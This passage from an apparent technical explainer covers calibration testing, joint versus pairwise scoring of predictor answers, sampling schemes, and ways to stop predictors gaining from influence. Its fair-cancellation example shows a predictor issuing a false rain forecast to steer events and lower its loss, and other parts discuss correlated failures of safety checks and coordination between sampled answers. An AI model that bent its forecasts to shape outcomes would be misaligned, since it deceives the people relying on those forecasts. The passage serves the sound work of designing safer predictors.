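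Other researchers look at different questions about the same source. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) trains language models to predict sequences of answers from a source, such as a student. It treats uncertainty about the student as uncertainty about the student's future answers given earlier ones.

Two papers concern testing. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) points out that groups of predictions with the same mean but different variances can each be miscalibrated while their errors cancel out. For example, "yes" might occur 60% of the time when a model reports 0.5 with low variance and 40% of the time when it reports 0.5 with high variance. The paper proposes an error measure that evaluates each group separately. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies the rate at which testers can estimate second-order calibration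 error.

### What pairs miss

Two fair coin tosses give two bits. A third bit, their exclusive-or, is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Any two of the three bits behave like independent fair coin tosses, but the three together can take only four of the eight possible combinations. The table shows the average log loss in bits.

| Bits scored together | Predictor that treats all bits as independent | Predictor that knows the rule |
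|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 3 | 2 |

Suppose three safety checks each approve half the time, and a dangerous project needs all three approvals. If the checks are independent, all three approve with probability 1/8. If the number of approvals is always odd, the probability is 1/4, and if it is always even, the probability is 0. Every pair of checks is independent in all three cases, so a developer who scores only pairs of answers cannot distinguish the three cases. The same construction works for larger groups, so scoring triples can miss a rule that links four answers.

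For rare errors, the difference can be enormous. Suppose ten checks on a request each err independently with probability θ, which varies between requests with mean and standard deviation both 0.01. If θ is 0 for half the requests and 0.02 for the rest, all ten checks err together with probability 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. If θ is 1 for about one request in 10,000 and just under 0.01 for the others, they do so with probability about 10⁻⁴. The mean and variance of θ are the same in both cases, so the errors of any two checks on the same request have the same joint distribution.

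A developer who knows which answers a harm requires can score those answers together or ask the predictor directly how probable the harm is. Covering every group of answers is not feasible, since 1,000 questions contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

### Joint forecasts and separately sampled answers

Even a perfect joint forecast does not determine how separately sampled answers relate, because the sampler draws them after the forecast is made. For example, if a predictor gives the right probability for every question about the two coins and a program separately samples two tosses of one coin, the relation between the sampled tosses still depends on how the program draws them.

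| How the program samples | Both heads, fair coin | Both heads, one-sided coin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Separate queries, independent random numbers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Separate queries, one shared random number | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First toss written into the second query, independent random numbers | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Only the last method is right for both coins, but separate queries with independent random numbers are enough if the developer only wants to prevent coordination.

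The last method suits simulations of a hypothetical coin. A program should discard the sampled tosses once the pair is complete, because sampled answers are not evidence about the real world, as in the example of rain in Montreal.

### When joint scoring rewards influence

Adding up the losses on two questions can reward a predictor for making the second question easier. Suppose rain on Saturday and a fair opening on Sunday each have probability 0.5, but the organisers will cancel the fair if they read a rain forecast of 0.9 or more. An honest predictor loses 1 bit on each question, or 2 in total. If it forecasts 0.9 for rain, it loses 1.74 bits on average on Saturday's question and nothing on Sunday's, because it can predict with certainty that the fair will not open.

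As with the random walk, this reward disappears if the developer trains on fixed data, such as records of past weekends, because a forecast made during training cannot change whether a past fair opened. *From Predictions to Decisions* makes the same distinction between predicting a stream of data and choosing which slot machine to play, where each choice determines what the player sees next.

A fixed dataset is not quite enough, because training may include simulated consequences of the predictor's own forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that no training signal pass back through a simulated release. One way they suggest to do this is to separate the loss on questions about the dataset and its causes from the loss on questions about the future, and to prevent the second loss from changing the answers to the first questions. They have not yet analysed whether this satisfies their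 formal definition of consequence-invariance.

Joint scoring also affects what a predictor with memory learns to store. *From Predictions to Decisions* proves that if a predictor updates its parameters from one observation at a time and forecasts a sequence almost optimally, its parameters must retain nearly all the information that past data provide about future outcomes jointly. Scoring a whole sequence without resets therefore trains the predictor to carry useful information from one query to the next, which a stateless design avoids, even if the data are fixed.

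The developer can keep the predictor's first answer from affecting its second by resetting the predictor before each question and writing the recorded first outcome, not the predictor's sampled answer, into the second query. If the second query included the sampled answer, training on the total loss could favour first answers that make the second question easier to predict.
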